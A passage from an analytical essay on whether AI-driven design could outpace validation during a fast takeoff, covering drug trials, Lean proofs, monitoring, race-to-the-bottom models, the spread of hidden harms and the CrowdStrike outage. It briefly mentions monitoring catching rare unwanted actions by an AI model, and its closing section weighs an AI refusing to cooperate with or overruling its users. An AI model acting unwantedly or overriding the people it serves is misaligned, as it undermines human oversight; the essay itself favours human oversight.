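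Agreement between two simulators doesn't solve this, since both may have learned from the same data and share the same gaps. The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) that companies should test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. They would let some drugs skip a trial, such as biosimilars, which are near copies of approved biological medicines. Laboratories can compare a biosimilar with the original in such detail that a trial of its effectiveness may add little. But they think no prediction can replace a trial for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tried in humans.

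The same problem exists outside medicine. A year of testing on a power cable represents 40 years of service only if engineers know how the insulation's life depends on voltage. They have decades of data on ordinary polyethylene. If an AI invented a better plastic, they would have to measure that relationship again, and they might still miss a slow type of failure that the old plastic didn't have.

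Teslo describes a loop in which AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs and predict their effects, so it can improve no faster than the trials supply those data. She proposes running more small, early human trials and adopting a system like Australia's, where sponsors of most such trials need approval from an ethics committee but only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as sites in the United States.

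Faster early trials would help most with effects that appear in days or weeks. For slower effects, the best opportunity is old data that nobody has fully used, as with bone density. Researchers can then use one good surrogate or simulator for many drugs, which supports Amodei's view that AI will gradually find ways around slow experiments. But a takeoff lasting one to three years would end before anyone could collect new five-year data.

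### What a computer-checked proof settles

A proof can replace a lot of software testing. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove that it does this for every possible input. A second program checks each step of the proof.

AI now does much of this work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how AI systems use Lean, a language for checkable proofs, to help prove that cryptographic code already in production is correct. Ten AI agents also wrote a file compression program in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original.

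kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt in April 2026 to break that program. An AI agent ran it about 106 million times in 19 hours, using inputs designed to make it fail. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is an excellent result, since such errors have plagued ordinary compression software for decades. It did find two faults that the proofs did not cover. One was in the underlying software that runs all Lean programs. The other was in the part that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. A tiny file that falsely claimed to contain an enormous amount of data could make it crash.

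A proof's reliability also depends on the program that checks it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw in its checker that could have allowed a malicious program to get a false theorem accepted as proved (Lean, 2026). Such flaws are rare, and engineers can reduce the risk by using a second, independent checker.

A proof can reveal some errors without waiting for them to occur. If engineers had tried to prove that the Boeing 787's generator control units would never shut themselves down in normal operation, the proof would have failed at the counter that overflows after 248 days.

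All this is verification, which doesn't show whether the specification is right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, writes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. In one of his examples, an AI wrote a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

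An automated test found that mistake, so AI can help with specifications too. Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several versions of a program, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ and has the user indicate which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

These methods work when the user knows the right answer. A cryptographic specification is largely mathematics, and mathematicians can settle what it should be. But an engineer who has never thought about dimmer switches can't say how an electricity meter should handle one, so the meter's software could be proved to meet its specification and still overcharge customers. Boeing also couldn't have learned from a proof how ordinary crews would react to the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

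If AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers should expect fewer coding errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors will come from false assumptions about the world. Engineers will then need to devote more of their testing to real conditions of use.

### Closer monitoring

Monitoring can't make a harm develop faster, but it may reveal a sign of the harm before it becomes serious. A blood test can show liver damage while a patient still feels well, and a sensor can detect a crack before a part breaks. AI could read far more of these measurements than doctors or engineers have time for.

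Monitoring works particularly well for software because developers can observe many copies at once, as Anthropic did when it found rare unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1. Monitoring could also reveal changes in users. If the Polish colonoscopy clinics had tracked how often doctors found growths without AI, they might have noticed the fall within months, though they would still have needed to find the cause.

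But someone has to know what to measure. The researchers testing odanacatib had scans of the women's bones, which could not show their risk of stroke. An AI that had read the research on artery walls might have suggested monitoring the women's blood vessels too. It would still have needed patient data to learn whether blocking the enzyme raised or lowered the risk of stroke, and by how much.

Closer monitoring also produces more false alarms. If researchers track 200 unrelated measurements and count a difference as a warning when it has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, a harmless drug will set off about ten warnings. They can use a stricter threshold, but they then need more patients or more time to detect a real harm. Even if a harm has an early sign, monitoring protects only people who have not yet used the product long enough to suffer lasting damage. A company that gives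 a drug to a thousand people first can stop when the sign appears. If ten million people started taking it in the same month, the sign would appear in all of them at about the same time.

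## Would competition during a fast takeoff cut validation short, and how many people could a missed error reach?

If AI can't make slow harms appear sooner, companies and governments may stop waiting to see whether they occur. During a fast takeoff, competition would probably shorten validation most for products that nobody has to approve before sale, and least for medicines and airliners. The damage from a missed error would depend largely on how quickly people adopted the product. If a harm stayed hidden for 18 months, a new treatment could reach anywhere from a few hundred thousand people to more than two billion in that time.

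### Reasons to hurry

Suppose AI systems are aligned with human interests and much better than people at designing drugs, devices and grid equipment. Every six months, they produce a better version of each product. If a trial takes three years, the design is six versions behind the latest one by the time a regulator approves it.

A company could start a trial of every generation. After the first three years, it would win a new approval every six months, but it would have to run six trials at once, and each approved design would have only six months of sales before its successor arrived. A company that could afford only one trial at a time would always be selling a design between six and twelve generations old. Both companies would have good reason to ask for shorter trials, or to argue that a new design is similar enough to an old one to reuse its evidence.

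*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of progress in a decade. At that rate, 30 years of ordinary progress would occur during a three-year trial. When MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the last century into a decade, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific and the first crewed moon landing are less than four years apart, whereas certifying the 737 MAX took about five years.

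But their forecast doesn't depend on shorter drug trials. They argue that a century's worth of progress could happen even if medicine made none, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. Countries could therefore keep their trial rules intact during a takeoff, while medicine fell far behind other fields.

Some patients would die during that delay. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, up to 3,000 people it would have saved could die during a three-year trial. If it would save 100,000 a year, up to 300,000 could die. The true loss is smaller when patients already have a fairly good approved drug. The danger of a hidden harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the benefit, so even a regulator with no rivals should accept less evidence for a much better drug. This makes it hard to tell a sensible change in the rules from impatience.

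Countries may also compete. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that countries willing to take shortcuts on safety would get ahead, and that more careful ones would lower their standards to keep up. The US government already cites faster trials in China and Australia as a reason for Operation TrialBlazer. A company can seek its first approval wherever the wait is shortest, and patients with enough money can travel there. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to evidence that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. A takeoff might therefore make voters more cautious, if the new wealth reached them before governments had to decide whether to lower their standards.

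Regulators would also have far more applications to read. Suppose an agency can review 60 new drugs a year and AI raises the number of applications to 600. After three years, the backlog would be 1,620 drugs, which would take 27 years to review at the same rate. The agency could hire more people, use AI to review the files or examine each drug less closely. AI reviewers could read quickly, but if they resembled the models that designed the drugs, they might miss the same errors. Hospitals would also have to find patients for ten times as many trials.

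### A mathematical model of a race

Competitors may cut safety even if they would all prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

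Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are *n* teams, that none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

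*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at total safety, if that formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
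| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises when teams know more about capabilities, because a team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and knows a rival is close behind. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. When none of five teams knows any team's capability, including its own, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

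The model fits regulated industries badly because its teams choose their own safety level, whereas a drug company must satisfy a regulator. If a regulator enforced a minimum *s* of 0.95, the risk could not exceed 5%, however many teams competed. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that Armstrong add a government regulator to the model.

The model also has a single winner, but later products often do well. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its kind to reach the market, and it became the best-selling drug in the world. Finally, a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, but a dangerous drug usually hurts its maker most and sends customers to its rivals. After withdrawing Vioxx, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

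These differences make the model too pessimistic about medicines and airliners, at least as long as regulators don't lower their minimum. Companies can lobby for a lower minimum, and countries can undercut each other's minimums. The model fits competition between governments better, because no authority above them sets a minimum.

### Why the brakes might hold

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been very common. Their examples include steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in those industries neglected safety because other people bore the cost and customers couldn't judge the risk. The races ended once regulation, such as inspections and legal liability, made companies bear the cost themselves.

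Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and its owner later gave up on robotaxis. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible, but three companies are a tiny sample, and Waymo's wealthy parent company, Alphabet, could afford to be patient.

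In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a University of California, Berkeley study of commercial aviation, Will Hunt found little evidence of an AI race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly report that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. They think this worked mainly because regulators could penalise companies that fell short.

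Hunt's evidence is reassuring about ordinary competition. But an airline in 2020 had little to gain from putting a neural network in the cockpit a year before its rivals, and a fast takeoff could make such a lead much more valuable. The 737 MAX also shows that competition can weaken validation in a strictly regulated industry when the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries, because most accidents harm the country that allowed them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race and provoked a strong public backlash in many countries. The comparison works well for an AI that controls a power grid but less well for a drug, because patients who are refused the drug at home can see people abroad recovering.

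Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are among those who most expect human and organisational change to set the pace, even though they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. They criticise people who treat downstream obstacles as irrelevant to a superintelligence, and also people who name clinical trials as an obstacle without considering how to reduce it. The next question, they argue, is how to make drug testing faster, perhaps with more computer simulation and different regulatory institutions.

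In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that safety regulation might fail if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. They also explain that regulation has worked better for transport than for social media because investigators can usually trace a crash to a vehicle, while researchers still disagree about what harm social media causes. Slow medical harms are also hard to trace. A stroke 18 months after someone starts taking a drug looks like any other stroke, so neither customers nor courts can easily punish the company responsible.

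### Wars, emergencies and unregulated products

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and the checks that slow deployment are weakest in wartime. In December 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, the FDA allowed the US military to give troops drugs for unapproved uses without their consent. About 250,000 of them took pyridostigmine, a pill meant to protect against nerve gas, although nobody had shown that it protected people. Researchers still disagree about whether it contributed to the chronic illness that many veterans later developed.

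In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, fears wild swings between rapid deployment and public backlash. In the worst case, governments would be cautious about the wrong things, holding back self-driving cars and medical AI while speeding up autonomous weapons.

Emergencies loosen the rules less than wars do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA accepted two months of follow-up instead of six, but it required large trials. A takeoff could create many comparable emergencies. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or more than 800,000 a month. If AI designed a convincing cure, a government could reasonably treat every month of waiting as an emergency. It might face similar claims of urgency about heart disease, dementia and malaria in the same year, and the emergency rules could become the normal ones.

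Some products need no approval. Americans can buy dietary supplements that no regulator has approved, and developers can release a general-purpose AI model after days of testing. Barak writes that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched less than four years before his essay. Many of them ask it about their health, although no medical regulator has approved it for that use. This is at least a partial exception to the claim that people adopt AI slowly for consequential tasks.

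### How far a hidden harm could spread

Suppose that a single dose of a new treatment eventually harms one person in 10,000, and that the harm takes 18 months to appear. If a million people a month start the treatment, 18 million will have taken it by the time the first of them falls ill. About 1,800 will be harmed. If the treatment instead starts with 10,000 users and the number doubles every month, the total after 18 months is

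10,000 × 2¹⁸ = 2.6 billion

and about 260,000 people will be harmed.

No drug company could keep up monthly doubling for that long today. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots that build factories and more robots could eventually double industrial output every few years, or even every few months. Software can spread faster than drugs or industrial goods, because a company can send an update to all its users in a day.

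Doctors would also need more than one case to recognise the problem. Let *K* be the number of cases they need, *p* the share of users who are harmed, *L* the time before the harm appears and *d* the time in which the number of users doubles. When case number *K* appears, about *K*/*p* people took the treatment at least *L* ago. The number of users has since doubled *L*/*d* times, so

people exposed = (*K*/*p*) × 2^(*L*/*d*)

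people eventually harmed = *K* × 2^(*L*/*d*)

The rarity of the harm, *p*, cancels out of the second formula because more people use the treatment before anyone notices a rarer harm, but a smaller share of them are injured. The number of people injured depends mostly on how many times the number of users doubles while the harm is hidden. The table assumes that doctors recognise the problem at the tenth case and that everyone then stops using the treatment.

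| Users double every | Doublings in 18 months | People exposed | Eventually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 280,000 | 28 |
| 6 months | 3 | 800,000 | 80 |
| 3 months | 6 | 6.4 million | 640 |
| 2 months | 9 | 51 million | 5,100 |
| 1 month | 18 | Everyone in the world | About 800,000 |

Ten cases may be too few if the harm is a common illness such as a stroke. Doctors might then need hundreds of extra cases and a comparison group before they suspected the treatment.

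### What would limit the toll

Most people exposed to a harmful product are not injured, and many injuries are mild. If two billion people used a product and it injured one in 10,000, 200,000 people would be hurt. That would be a nuisance if the injury were a rash, but one of the worst medical disasters in history if it were liver failure.

People can also stop using some products before they are harmed. Suppose a drug does lasting damage only after a year of daily use, and the damage becomes visible at 18 months. With a million new users a month, 6 million people would have passed the one-year mark when the first cases appeared. If the number of users instead started at 10,000 and doubled every month, only 640,000 would have passed it, because nearly all of the 2.6 billion users would have started recently. The faster launch would then harm fewer people if everyone stopped immediately. But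 nobody can count on stopping in time with a new drug. Some patients who took fialuridine, the hepatitis drug, became severely ill after they had stopped.

Harms rarely take the same time to appear in everyone, so a few early cases may give a warning. If 1% of the people harmed by the single-dose treatment fell ill after six months instead of 18, the first early case would appear when about 7 million people had taken it in the steady launch, or 64 million in the doubling one. Someone would still have to connect that one patient's illness to the treatment.

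A variety of products also limits how many people an error can reach. If 20 companies sell different drugs for the same disease and share the market equally, a fault in one drug reaches a twentieth of the patients. That protection would be much weaker if all 20 companies relied on the same AI model and it made the same mistake about the liver for each of them.

Staged rollout is the remedy that companies and regulators control most directly. If an error harms one person in 10,000, then by the rule of three, a first group of 30,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one person who is harmed. A company that watched this group for 18 months before treating anyone else could keep the expected number of victims to about three. But it would need to know how long to wait, and 18 months is a large part of a takeoff that lasts one to three years.

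A company that doesn't know how long a harm might stay hidden can limit how fast its number of users grows. If the number of people taking a drug doubles only every six months, a harm that takes 18 months to appear will eventually injure eight times as many people as must be injured before the problem is recognised. But at that rate, going from 10,000 users to a billion takes more than eight years. The company could give the drug first to patients who are likely to die without it, since they would benefit most and have the least reason to worry about a late side effect.

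### The CrowdStrike update

Staged rollout delays a release much less when faults appear immediately. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update to help detect new kinds of attack, and computers that installed it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

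CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in the software, where one part was written for 21 inputs but another supplied only 20. The fault had been present since that version's release in February. A stress test and four earlier updates didn't expose it because they all accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value. The program that checked updates before release approved this one because it, too, was written for 21 inputs.

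Almost five months of trouble-free use had therefore provided no evidence about this fault. Once the July update arrived, the fault was a common-mode failure, meaning that a backup computer running the same software and update would crash too.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 of them. The affected services included 239 that patients' care might depend on, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. Among the services whose recovery they timed, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days. The study measured lost connections, so it can't show how many patients were harmed. It also can't prove that CrowdStrike caused every outage that day.

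CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff. It didn't do this for its quick updates, which were meant to keep up with attackers, so competition with attackers gave it a reason to skip a step that would have limited the damage. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates to successive groups of users, watching for problems before each expansion.

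The faulty file contained no AI, but a company that supplies one model to thousands of hospitals could make a similar mistake. That mistake might take longer to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that starts missing one more tumour in every hundred will look normal until someone compares its answers with later diagnoses. An hour between stages would be far too short to catch the error.

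### Would a well-meaning AI insist on trials?

An AI that cared about patients would know that it couldn't foresee every harm that appears slowly. It would have no bonus or share price that depended on an early launch. It might also worry about mistakes its copies shared, since one false belief could affect hundreds of its designs.

AI might make it easier for rivals to wait for validation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help competitors negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. If every company had to complete a three-year trial and could verify that the others were doing the same, none would fall behind its rivals by completing its own.

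But concern for patients can also be a reason to skip the trial. Suppose a drug would save 100,000 lives a year, but an AI estimates a 1% chance that it has a hidden harm that would kill a million people before anyone noticed. A three-year trial would certainly reveal the harm. Running the trial would lead to 297,000 deaths on average, because there is a 99% chance that the drug is safe and 300,000 people would die waiting for it. Skipping the trial would lead to 10,000 deaths on average. An AI that simply minimised expected deaths would release the drug at once, and would choose the trial only if it put the chance of the hidden harm above about 23%.

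The answer therefore depends on whether the AI's 1% is accurate, and nobody could check that without waiting for three-year results. A well-meaning AI could be overconfident. A wiser one would raise its estimate to allow for this, but perhaps only to 5% or 10%, which would still favour skipping the trial.

An AI's errors might also be linked. If a hundred drugs each carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, society should expect about one disaster. If all the risks came from the same uncertain belief about human biology, there would probably be no disasters, but a small chance of dozens. People might reasonably want trials to avoid that possibility, even if requiring them led to more deaths on average.

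A careful AI would probably recommend something between immediate release and a full trial. It could propose treating the sickest patients first, keeping a comparison group, and widening access as results came in. That would save many of the people who would die during a long wait, and limit the harm if the AI was wrong.

A company whose rival is about to launch could ignore its AI's advice to run a trial. Developers could try to build an AI that refused to cooperate, but Barak argues against relying on an AI's character in this way. He is discussing abuses of political power, where he thinks that an AI often lacks the context to judge what its users are doing and that society shouldn't give it the autonomy to overrule them. He would rather strengthen human oversight and give the overseers good AI tools. For a new drug, that means a regulator with the legal power to require a trial, even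 when the company's AI concludes that patients would be better off without one.
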